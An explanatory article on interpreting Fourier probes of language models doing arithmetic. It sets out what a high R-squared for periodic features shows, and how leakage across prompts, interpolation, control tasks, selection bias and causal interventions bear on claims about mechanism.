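# Fourier probes and mechanism: what a high R-squared for periodic features does and does not show

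## What is a Fourier probe, and why was its score read as evidence of mechanism?

A Fourier probe is a linear regression that predicts the sine and cosine of a number from a neural network's internal state. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use it mostly on language models that do arithmetic. The probe's score is its R-squared, the share of the variation in the sine or cosine that the regression predicts on data not used to fit it. Probes of several language models score high at periods that suit decimal notation, such as 2, 5 and 10. Researchers have read such scores as evidence that the models compute with periodic features, which is a claim about what the network does as well as what a regression can predict.

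### Activations and the prompt "a+b="

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, the open-weight model from Meta on which much of this work rests, has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, so the prompt "17+25=" becomes a 17, a plus sign, a 25 and an equals sign. The model is a transformer, a stack of layers, and at each layer and each token position it holds a vector of several thousand numbers, the activation. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at its own position. Both parts add their output to the vector already there, as Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, write it:

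h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + Attn⁽ˡ⁾ + MLP⁽ˡ⁾

The running vector h is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it rather than replacing it, so information from an early layer can persist into late ones even if those layers don't use it.

The token's position also matters because the model processes text from left to right. The activation on the first number can reflect the 17 but not the 25 that follows. Information about the sum can appear only after the model has read both numbers, and researchers usually look for it on the equals sign, where the model must produce the answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) took the activations on the equals sign for sums of two numbers between 1 and 100, and fitted a separate pair of probes at each layer for every period from 1 to 150.

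### What the probe predicts

For an integer n and a period T, the Fourier feature is the pair

cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)

The pair places n on a circle that takes T steps to go round. With n = 17 and T = 10, the angle is 612 degrees, or one full turn plus 252 degrees. The cosine is about −0.31 and the sine about −0.95. The numbers 7, 27 and 107 land on the same point, because the position at period 10 depends only on the last digit. The probe needs both coordinates because numbers such as 3 and 7 have the same cosine at period 10 and differ only in the sign of the sine.

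Period 2 is an exception because the sine is zero for every integer, while the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B to sharpen these circles, leaves out the sine at that period.

A period of 100 alone is enough to distinguish the numbers from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers lie very close together on that circle. Short periods separate them more widely. At period 2, for example, 17 and 18 are on opposite sides of the circle. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar split, in which long periods approximate the size of the answer and short periods determine which nearby number is correct.

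### Fitting and scoring

Let yᵢ be one target for example i, say the cosine at period 10, and hᵢ the activation for that example. Ridge regression picks the weight vector w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The penalty matters because an activation has thousands of coordinates, while an experiment on two-digit numbers has about a hundred distinct values to learn from. With so many weights and so few values, a regression can fit much of the data by chance. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) probes language models for places and dates and chooses λ in a typical way, by trying a range of values and keeping the one that predicts best in cross-validation within the training data. But the loss that Feucht and colleagues state for their probes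 is the squared error with no penalty.

The score has to come from examples that played no part in the fit. In k-fold cross-validation the researcher splits the examples into k parts, fits the probe on all but one of them, predicts the part left out, and repeats this until every part has had its turn. Anything else that depends on data, such as the rescaling of the activations or the choice of λ, must also come from the training parts alone. The held-out predictions ŷᵢ then go into

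R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the targets. Perfect prediction gives 1, guessing the mean every time gives 0, and anything worse than that is negative. The sine at period 2 has no R² at all, since its variance is zero.

R² values are easier to judge as distances on the unit circle. Over complete cycles of any period above 2, each coordinate has variance one half, so an R² of 0.9 on both coordinates leaves the predicted point typically 0.32 away from the true one. That error is about half the distance between neighbouring digits on the period-10 circle (0.62), but about five times the distance between neighbouring numbers on the period-100 circle (0.06). *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counts a period as readable once both coordinates reach an R² of 0.5, which is a fairly low bar because the typical error there is 0.71. It also makes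 a separate comparison with what a smooth, non-periodic readout of the number would predict.

The two weight vectors for one period span a plane in activation space, called the Fourier plane. Applying both probes to an activation gives a point in that plane. Plots of these points, which show the numbers arranged in a ring by their last digit, are a large part of why this research is persuasive.

### Two measurements that look similar

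The Fourier spectrum of number embeddings needs no labels. An embedding e(n) is the vector that the model assigns to the token n before any layer has run. The researcher takes the embeddings of 0 to N − 1 in order and applies a discrete Fourier transform along n:

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) e^(−2πiνn)

The spectrum has a spike at period 10 when ‖F(ν)‖² at ν = 1/10 is large compared with its values at neighbouring frequencies. This procedure doesn't fit a model or make predictions, so it has no held-out score.

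A classifier for n mod T is trained on different labels, the T possible remainders. It is a logistic regression that assigns each embedding or activation to one of these classes, and its score is an accuracy, often corrected for chance. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, computed both the spectrum and the classifier's score for networks of about 300 million parameters trained on identical text. For n mod 10, the transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance even though its spectrum had more power at period 10 than the transformer's. This can happen because the spectrum reflects how far apart the average embeddings of the remainder classes lie, while the classifier's accuracy also depends on how widely individual numbers scatter around those averages. In the LSTM, the scatter was too wide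 for the classifier to tell the classes apart. A spike in a spectrum is therefore no substitute for a probe score, although researchers sometimes treat the two as interchangeable.

The Fourier probe outputs a position on a circle, whereas the classifier chooses among unordered labels. A high score shows that this information is linearly available, but the network can encode it without arranging numbers in a circle. Suppose a network kept the last digit in ten on-off units, one for each digit. The cosine and sine at period 10 would each be a weighted sum of those units, so the probe would score a perfect 1. It would also score 1 at periods 5 and 2, because the last digit determines those features too.

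### How periodic features came to language models

Interest in sines and cosines began with much smaller networks. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and found that it added them as angles on a circle. They first noticed periodic patterns in the embeddings, the attention and the neurons, which they called "suggestive evidence". They claimed that the network used this algorithm only after they had examined the weights and run ablations.

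Zhou and colleagues extended the idea to a pretrained language model the next year. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.74 percent accuracy. When they applied a Fourier transform to each attention and MLP module's contribution to the answer, a few periods stood out, around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The embeddings of many other pretrained models had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

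Later in 2024, Levy and Geva fitted what is in effect a Fourier probe for single digits in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. Their least-squares map takes an activation to the point (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)), where t is a digit in base b, and they read the digit from the point's angle. They fitted the map on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested it on the other 200. In base 10, it recovered every digit of a number 91 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Accuracy stayed below 20 percent in most other bases, with base 5 a partial exception. Reading the whole number from a single circle of 2,000 steps succeeded less than 1 percent of the time.

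In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reversed the regression, predicting the activation from the number. They used nine functions, a straight line plus the sine and cosine at periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and called the resulting shape a helix. From this fit and a set of interventions, they argued that three mid-sized language models add by rotating helices. Their title includes the verb "use", as the title of Zhou and colleagues' earlier paper did. The probes of Feucht and colleagues, which had a regression for each layer and period, grew out of these papers.

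### From "decodable" to "used"

Probing predates Fourier probes, and so does the tendency to read too much into its results. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) surveyed the method in language processing and found that researchers took a good score as evidence of a representation's quality, its readability or the extractability of some property, often without defining these terms. Sometimes they also took it as evidence of how the model achieves its behaviour. One argument for this last interpretation was that a linear probe is too simple to compute a feature itself, so any feature it finds must be one the model uses. Belinkov objects that the probe and the model are trained separately, so the probe's score reflects the activations and does not take the model's original task into account.

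In the case of numbers the inference has more going for it than usual. The parts of a transformer read the residual stream largely through linear maps, so what a linear probe can extract, a later layer could extract too. Trigonometry also supplies a reason to want these particular features:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A network that holds the sine and cosine of a and of b has the values it needs to compute the cosine of a + b, and a small network that computes it this way already existed. When the same values were found in Llama, it was natural to infer that Llama used the same method. The weak step in that inference is assuming that a later layer does extract these values because it could.

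Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, take that step in the course of a single experiment. They ask whether a model utilises the same representation of numbers throughout its computation. To find out, they fit a sinusoidal probe on one layer and measure how accurately it decodes numbers from the other layers. The accuracy stays high everywhere except at the first and last layers, and they conclude that language models operate in one consistent representation. But the residual stream would carry a code forward unchanged even if no later layer ever read it, and the paper itself credits the residual stream with most of the consistency. What the experiment supports is that the code persists. (Elsewhere the paper reports that strengthening the sinusoidal structure can reduce arithmetic errors, which is evidence about use.)

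More recent work tends to distinguish decoding a feature from showing that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, warns that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that nothing downstream accesses. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) says that observing its Fourier components "does not by itself establish that the model uses them". *A minimal probe of task modeling* goes further and classifies the periodic features it decodes as correlates.

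### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

A high score can be the opening evidence for any of four claims, each stronger than the one before.

1. The feature is decodable: a probe of a stated kind predicts it from the activations.
2. Training put it there: the feature is present because of what the network learned, and would not be decodable anyway.
3. The network uses it: changing the feature changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.
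4. It is part of a named algorithm: the network computes the answer by a specified series of steps in which the feature has a specified role.

Showing that a feature is decodable requires a held-out R² and some measure of what the probe could have fitted by itself. The usual measure is a control task, which Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang. It involves training the same probe on arbitrary labels and subtracting that score from the score on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity. If a probe predicts arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, its score is little evidence about the activations.

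To show that training put the feature there, a researcher needs a baseline without the training in question, such as a copy of the network with random weights, the token embeddings before the first layer, or word vectors from a much simpler method. These baselines often do surprisingly well. Belinkov reports that a probe can decode a good deal of information even from random features. In Barenholtz's comparison, fixed word vectors predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, against 0.88 to 0.91 for the language model Llama-2. Llama-2 scored much higher, but a score of 0.55 would also have looked like a finding, even though fixed word vectors can reach it without a network. For numbers, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-2-XL trained on addition from random weights had no sign of Fourier features and was less accurate than the pretrained model. Adding pretrained token embeddings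 to a randomly initialised model brought it to perfect test accuracy. This suggests that the features come from pretraining, but it doesn't show what in the pretraining text was responsible.

No score can show that the network uses a feature, however many baselines accompany it. That claim needs an intervention: the researcher changes the activation partway through the computation, lets the remaining layers run, and looks at the output. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes something. For a single direction ŵ of length one, *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives the formula

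h' = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

which subtracts the part of h that lies along ŵ and leaves everything else alone. To ablate a Fourier plane one removes both of its directions, after making them perpendicular. A researcher can also ablate a neuron, an attention head or a whole band of frequencies. If accuracy falls, the network depended on something in what was gone, but almost any damage lowers accuracy to some degree. *Refit the Probe* therefore compares the drop with what happens on removing random directions, and with controls matched for how much of the activation they take away. A null result is ambiguous too, since the network may hold the same information along other directions.

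Ablation tests whether the network can do without a feature. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* tests both whether performance on modular arithmetic suffers without a small set of Fourier components and whether a clean reconstruction from those components alone is enough to solve the task. An interchange intervention tests whether a feature carries the particular value that the hypothesis assigns to it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines an interchange as the output for one input with chosen variables set to the values they would have had under another input. Suppose the original prompt is "12+35=" and the counterfactual prompt is "40+21=". A researcher who thinks that some part of the activation holds the first number copies that part from the counterfactual run into the original run and predicts the answer 75. If the part holds the sum,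 the answer should be 61. If it does nothing, the answer stays at 47. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. Copying a whole activation is usually called activation patching.

This leaves the problem of which part to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method as a replacement for brute-force search, and Feucht and colleagues write the swap as

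h' = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Here h_o is the activation on the original prompt and h_c is the activation on the counterfactual prompt. R is a matrix with one row for each dimension of the residual stream and k perpendicular columns of length one. Multiplying an activation by Rᵀ gives its k coordinates inside the subspace. The bracket is the difference between the two sets of coordinates, and R turns that difference back into a vector in the residual stream. The result matches h_c inside the subspace and h_o outside it. Setting Rᵀh_c to zero ablates the subspace.

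Gradient descent adjusts R, with the network's weights frozen, to bring the output after the swap as close as possible to the answer that the causal hypothesis predicts. The researcher chooses k, the number of dimensions in the subspace. Feucht and colleagues tried values up to 16 for addition, and Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, settled on 22 of the 3,840 dimensions in Google's Gemma 4 12B. A variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size of the subspace along with its direction.

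DAS and the Fourier probe both return a linear subspace, but the probe is optimised to predict a label, while DAS is optimised to find directions that change the answer. The DAS objective contains no sines, cosines or periods, so it is a useful check on the probe. A researcher can first find the subspace that controls the answer, then measure how much of it lies in the Fourier planes. When Juan and colleagues did this, the most Fourier-aligned directions recovered 84 percent of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B and 23 percent in Gemma 4 12B.

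Even a clean result of this kind is not enough to show that a network uses a particular algorithm. An algorithm specifies which quantities the network computes, in what order, and how each follows from the ones before, so the evidence has to cover the steps as well as the quantities. It also has to favour that algorithm over its rivals. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue for a procedure called the "Clock", but they note that Zhong and colleagues had already found a competing one, the "Pizza", in some small transformers trained on modular addition. Both represent numbers on circles, so a Fourier probe would score well on either.

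Interchange accuracy is not conclusive either, because the network may compute a different variable from the one in the hypothesis. In the paper that introduced DAS, for example, the learned subspace for lexical entailment (the relation by which "dog" implies "animal") passed every interchange test, but the researchers found that it could be broken down into representations of which words were present.

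## What does cross-validation rule out, and what can a large probe still fit?

A Fourier probe with more weights than training examples can fit its training data perfectly. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a probe trained on one activation for each of 200 numbers has 4,096 weights and only 200 equations. Hastie (2020) points out in *Ridge Regularization* that least squares then has infinitely many solutions, all with zero training error.

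If a researcher replaced the cosines with 200 random values, the training R² would still be 1, as long as no activation was an exact linear combination of the others. Held-out scoring would reveal this kind of fit, because random values for 199 numbers carry no information about the value for the last one. The held-out R² would be around zero or below.

### What the ridge penalty does

The penalty λ limits the fit before any held-out scoring. Stack the activations as the rows of a matrix, subtract the mean of each column, and take the singular value decomposition. Each singular value s measures how strongly the activations vary along one direction. Without a penalty, the probe can match the labels fully along every direction. With one, it keeps only the fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the match, and the sum of these fractions is the probe's effective degrees of freedom:

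df(λ) = Σⱼ sⱼ² / (sⱼ² + λ)

*Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations* (2024) notes that this number can't exceed the smaller of the number of examples and the number of coordinates. Suppose 200 activations vary along 199 directions, of which 10 have s = 100, 40 have s = 10 and the other 149 have s = 1. At λ = 100, the probe keeps 99 percent of the match along the first group, half along the second and 1 percent along the third, so it has about 31 degrees of freedom instead of 199.

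So a ridge score depends on the size of a feature as well as on its presence. With the penalty λ, the probe best fits labels that line up with the directions in which the activations vary most. It can fit a periodic feature with a large amplitude almost fully but barely fit the same feature at a small amplitude, even though a later layer with large weights could still read it.

The formula for a probe's degrees of freedom doesn't include the labels, so the probe has the same number whether it is fitted to random values or to a cosine. You therefore can't tell from that number how much of a good score came from memorising.

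### Ten thousand prompts and 199 sums

Held-out scoring works only if the held-out examples are new in the respect that matters. The 10,000 prompts "a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99 outnumber the probe's 4,096 weights, but they have only 199 different sums, from 0 to 198. The sum 99 accounts for 100 prompts. In a random five-fold split, each held-out part has 2,000 prompts, and on average fewer than one of them has a sum that the training part lacks.

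Suppose each sum has an arbitrary value, such as 0.31 for 57 and −0.88 for 58. A probe that identifies the sum and has stored its value will predict the correct value for almost every held-out prompt, even though the values follow no rule.

A linear probe may well be able to memorise a value for each sum. Averaging the activations over all prompts with the same sum gives 199 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. If those vectors are linearly independent, some choice of weights maps each one to its assigned value. The accuracy on individual prompts then depends on how far they scatter around their averages and on the penalty strength λ. Cross-validation won't discourage memorising, because memorising also improves predictions on the held-out prompts. It will therefore tend to select a weak penalty.

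The cosine of the sum at period 10 can also be written as a table with one entry for each of the 199 possible sums. A probe could therefore score high on a random split of prompts either by finding a circular representation of the sum or by storing that table.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this kind of memorising in probes that predicted parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and recalling its tag. Its highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

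A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its selectivity was only 4.5. This is the usual, and fair, argument for linear probes. But the linear probe still memorised many of the random tags, although it is supposed to be too simple to learn anything by itself.

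Hewitt and Liang then tried constraining their probes. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and raised selectivity to 33.0. A penalty on the weights helped at some strengths, but stopping the training early had little effect on this task. The weak effect of early stopping matters for the probes of Feucht and colleagues, who trained each one for 500 passes over the data with no penalty in the loss, so little besides the length of training constrained the weights. A Fourier probe for a single target has only one weight vector, so its rank can't be reduced, but the researcher can still raise λ, train on fewer numbers, or first reduce the activations to a few principal components.

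The control task, adapted to sums, assigns a random angle φ(s) to each sum s and gives every prompt with that sum the targets cos φ(s) and sin φ(s). The control score is the average R² of the same probe, fit on the same folds, over repeated draws of the angles. A real R² of 0.95 with a control R² of 0.80 gives a selectivity of 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geography, instead uses 1 − (real error / control error) for its regressions. In this example the unexplained variance is 0.05 for the real targets and 0.20 for the control, so that measure gives 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75. Because 0.15 and 0.75 give very different impressions of the same result, it is a good idea to publish both raw scores.

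The control must assign one random value to each sum. If the researcher instead shuffles the labels among individual prompts, two prompts with the same sum will usually have different labels, and no probe can predict the held-out ones. The control then scores about zero however much the probe can memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning will recover an answer when copied into another run. States at earlier positions recover answers more often than those at later ones, so the control gives all the states at a position the same random label. A probe can then succeed only by identifying the position.

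Selectivity can mislead whether it is low or high. If a layer had one on-off unit for each sum, a linear probe would fit the cosine and the random values equally well, so selectivity would be zero even though the feature is perfectly decodable. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this doubt about control tasks in general, because the representation itself may contribute to the control score even when the labels are random. For numbers, high selectivity is weaker evidence than suggested by *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which treats it as a sign that the representation encodes the property. A slow cosine changes gradually from one sum to the next, while random values jump about, so a probe will fit the cosine better even if the activations only change gradually with the size of the sum.

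### Holding out numbers and blocks of numbers

Putting all the prompts with the same sum into the same fold prevents a probe from scoring well by storing a table of 199 values. A value stored for 57 no longer helps on the test data, because 57 never appears in both the training and test data, and the R-squared on the control task from the previous section drops to zero or below. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) similarly groups its regression folds by speaker, so that no speaker appears in both the training and test data.

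The probe can still interpolate. Suppose that 42 is in the held-out part while 41 and 43 are in training, and that nearby numbers have similar activations. Hastie shows that a ridge prediction depends on the new activation only through its inner products with the training activations, so training numbers that resemble 42 can dominate the result. In the simplest case the prediction for 42 is the average of the labels for 41 and 43. For a cosine, that average is

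½[cos(2π(n−1)/T) + cos(2π(n+1)/T)] = cos(2π/T) · cos(2πn/T)

which is the correct answer multiplied by cos(2π/T). The sine behaves the same way. Over complete cycles, the resulting score is

R² = 1 − (1 − cos(2π/T))²

Averaging a number's two neighbours gives an R² of 0.96 at period 10, and nothing in the activations has to repeat every ten numbers for this to work. The same procedure scores 0.95 at period 9 and 0.97 at period 11, neither of which has a special role in decimal notation. It scores 0.52 at period 5 and above 0.99 at period 20. At period 2 its R² is −3, because both neighbours of an even number are odd, and vice versa. A good held-out score at period 2 is therefore much harder to explain by interpolation than one at period 10.

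Holding out a whole block of consecutive numbers removes each number's close neighbours from the training set. If 40 to 49 are held out, the nearest training numbers to 45 are 39 and 50. A straight line between their period-10 cosines predicts 0.91 for 45, but the correct value is −1. A probe that has found a period-10 direction in the other decades will still predict 45 correctly.

The block has to be long relative to the period. On the period-100 circle, ten numbers cover only a tenth of the circumference, and a straight line across the gap is never off by more than about 0.06. But if the experiment covers only 0 to 99, a longer block removes a stretch of the circle that occurs nowhere else in the data, and the probe may fail for that reason alone. Slow periods need several complete cycles of numbers. (They have a further problem, which is that the size of a number can predict them.)

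| Held-out unit | What training still contains | How a probe can score without a periodic feature |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | Other prompts with the same sum | Store one value per sum |
| Whole numbers or sums | Usually the neighbours on both sides | Interpolate between neighbours |
| Blocks of consecutive numbers | Numbers outside the block | Interpolate across the gap, if the period is long |

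We can't use any of these splits to distinguish a circle from ten on-off units, one for each value of the last digit, because the training set still contains every digit. We could distinguish them by holding out all numbers that end in 7. The unit for 7 would then never be active in training, so the probe would not learn a useful weight for it, while a probe on a true circle could still place 7 between 6 and 8.

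Research that predicts brain activity from language models shows how much the choice of split can matter. In this research, scans taken close together in time are like neighbouring numbers. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built features that contained no language and recorded only which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were. With ridge regression and shuffled splits, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT-2-XL did. They also accounted for 81.5 percent of what GPT-2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7 percent in the other. When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the ranking of GPT-2-XL's layers nearly reversed, with a correlation of −0.93 between the layer scores from the two kinds of split in the first experiment.

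Fourier-probe studies could borrow two refinements from other fields. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for the same kind of brain research, also drops the samples at the edges of each held-out block, which lowers the scores further. If the numbers 40 to 49 were held out, this would mean leaving 39 and 50 out of training too. *Refnd* (2026) keeps a random split of protein fragments but separately scores the test items that have no close relative in training. For a linear model, the correlation falls from 0.60 on the whole test set to 0.45 on those items. A Fourier-probe study could do the same with almost no extra work by reporting results separately for held-out numbers that have two neighbours in training.

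### One embedding for each number

A probe of token embeddings has to be tested on numbers left out of its training set, because a model has only one embedding for each number. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) probed models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have between 1 and 72 billion parameters and a separate token for each integer from 0 to 999. Their probe had to identify the exact integer from its embedding. An ordinary classifier can't do this for a number it wasn't trained on, because its training included no examples of that output.

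Their solution was to give every integer a fixed code in advance. The sinusoidal probe uses a list of sines and cosines as the code:

f(x) = (W_out S)ᵀ (W_in x)

The learned matrix W_in compresses the embedding x to 100 numbers. The fixed matrix S holds the codes for all the integers, and the learned matrix W_out maps them into the same 100 dimensions. The probe picks the integer whose mapped code has the largest inner product with the compressed embedding. Because W_out applies to every code, training on other numbers also determines the output for 42. A second probe uses binary digits as the code. Two simpler probes predict the integer by linear regression, either directly or through its logarithm, and round the result.

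In 20-fold cross-validation, with all 1,000 integers as possible answers, the sinusoidal probe was almost perfect on most models and consistently beat the other three probes. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it failed on only four integers (0, 4, 977 and 999). Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings.

These results rule out a stored table, but the zero score on shuffled embeddings is only weak evidence against interpolation. Shuffling removes the similarity between neighbours along with any periodic pattern, so a probe that relied entirely on neighbours would fail that control too. With 20 random folds, about 90 percent of the test numbers have both neighbours in training, so a probe could interpolate between them. The sinusoidal probe's advantage over the binary one is also ambiguous. Slow sines give consecutive integers similar codes, while 511 and 512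 differ in all ten binary digits, so gradual change in the embeddings could be enough to favour the sinusoidal probe. The paper's better evidence for periodicity is the Fourier spectra of the embeddings, computed without the probe, which have a few strong frequencies in most of the models.

Unlike the other models, OLMo 2 32B has embeddings with no such regular pattern, and the sinusoidal probe does poorly on them, yet the model gets only 0.05 percent of additions wrong. A probe with a built-in structure may score low only because that structure is the wrong one.

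Kadlčík and colleagues also adjusted the embeddings of the four misread integers until the probe decoded them correctly. The model's error rate on additions involving those tokens fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent. This is some evidence that the decoded pattern affects how the model adds, although four tokens are a small sample and the adjustment could change anything in the embedding that affected the probe.

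In their follow-up on the inner layers, Štefánik and colleagues also put different numbers in the training and test sets, and their sinusoidal probes exceeded 90 percent accuracy in most cases. They found that wording can leak between the sets too. Probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts worked on other artificial prompts but transferred poorly to ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both. A study that uses a single template has the same wording in its training and test sets, even if it carefully separates the numbers.

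### Choosing the best of several thousand scores

Even with a sound split, the highest of many scores is biased upwards. Todd and colleagues plot an R² for each of 32 layers and 99 periods, which makes 3,168 combinations even without varying λ. If none of them contained any signal and sampling error gave each score a standard deviation of 0.05, a typical score would be near zero, but the highest of 3,168 independent scores would be about 0.18.

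In practice, adjacent layers have similar scores, so picking the best one inflates R² less. This inflation can't raise an R² near zero to 0.95, but it can easily make a modest score respectable or change which of several nearly equal layers a paper names as the best. The reason for choosing a period also matters. Feucht and colleagues added periods 50 and 100 partly because their R² was high and partly because they suit a base-10 system. The second reason needs no correction because it was available before anyone had seen a score.

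Nested cross-validation corrects for the search by keeping it away from the data that supply the final score:

1. Set aside one outer fold of numbers.
2. Within the remaining numbers, run a complete cross-validation for every combination of layer, period and λ, and pick the best.
3. Refit that one probe on all the remaining numbers and score it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and pool the held-out predictions into one R².

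Nested cross-validation estimates how well the whole procedure performs, including the search over layers. The search may select different layers in different outer folds, and a layer selected in only two of five folds is a weak candidate for the location of a mechanism. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) uses this approach for the penalty λ, leaving out whole stories at a time and choosing λ from seven values between 1 and 1,000,000 inside each training fold.

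Nested cross-validation doesn't prevent leakage. If both loops split by prompt, the final score is an unbiased estimate of how well the probe does on sums it has already seen. If the real score is the best result from a grid search, the control with random values should get the same search. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) sets a stricter standard and compares each real score with the most competitive of its controls, which include random features that vary as gradually over time as the real ones. For numbers, an equivalent control would use random features that vary as gradually from one number to the next as the activations do. This would test directly for interpolation.

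### The case for a more capable probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the assumption behind all of these precautions, that a probe should not be too good at learning. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a label, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Every probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, so they argue that researchers should use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is a normal part of knowing a language.

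Their argument is correct about information, but it has the strange implication that a probe could fit any period from the embeddings of numbers. The embedding of 17 identifies the token 17, and the number 17 determines its cosine at every period. Given enough training examples, a sufficiently capable probe would therefore reach an R-squared of 1 at periods 10, 7 and 13.7 on any network that gives each number its own vector, even an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues accept the general form of this conclusion. They prove, under a mild assumption, that a model's embeddings of a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence does. They recommend that researchers instead study how easily a probe can extract the information, but they do not offer a way to measure this.

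Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to convey the probe. In one version, the sender and receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to compress the next batch, so a probe that does well after a few examples makes the whole message short. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5 percent accurate on real parts of speech and 91.9 percent accurate on the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task. The code lengths differed much more. A second version of the code, which sends the probe's weights along with the labels, took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but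 the code for the random tags was still much longer.

Pimentel and colleagues proposed replacing random labels with a control that degrades the representation. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found the two approaches equivalent as long as the control is random, so the dispute over controls is narrower than it first seemed. In a review of the debate, Belinkov advises researchers to measure a probe's complexity when they want to know how easily a property can be extracted. That is the relevant question for Fourier features, which are appealing because a later layer could extract them with a simple linear map.

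The corresponding experiment for a Fourier probe is a learning curve. The researcher fits the probe on 10 numbers, then 20, 40, 80 and so on, and always tests it on the same block of numbers, far from the training range. If the activations contain a clean circle at period 10, the score should rise early, because a few examples of each final digit are enough to find the circle's plane. A probe that depends on interpolation will keep scoring badly, because the added training numbers are still far from the test block.

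## Can the statistics of written numbers produce the score?

A probe on a number's own token can reach a perfect score at period 10 even if the activation encodes only the number's last written digit. Testing on held-out numbers doesn't lower that score, because the digit is present in the activation and the probe decodes it correctly. The explanation needs another step for a probe on the equals sign of an addition prompt, because the model has to compute the sum before any information about how the sum is written can appear there.

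### What repeats every ten numbers

The last digit is the simplest case. A code of ten on-off units, one for each digit, is called one-hot, and any function g that repeats every ten integers is a weighted sum of those units:

g(n) = Σₖ g(k) dₖ(n), with k running from 0 to 9

Here dₖ(n) is 1 if n ends in k and 0 otherwise.

How easily a network can read a number's last digit depends on the tokeniser. Mistral 7B has one token per digit, as Levy and Geva note, so the last token of any number is its last digit. Only ten embeddings can occur there, and unless they are linearly dependent, a probe gets an R-squared of 1 at period 10 before the first layer has run. Llama 3 has a single token for 17 and another for 27, and anything those tokens have in common comes from training. GPT-2 is in between, with single tokens for 819 of the integers below 1,000. Tokenisers of its kind make single tokens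 from frequent strings, so the numbers it splits are probably mostly not round, in which case the token count carries some information about roundness.

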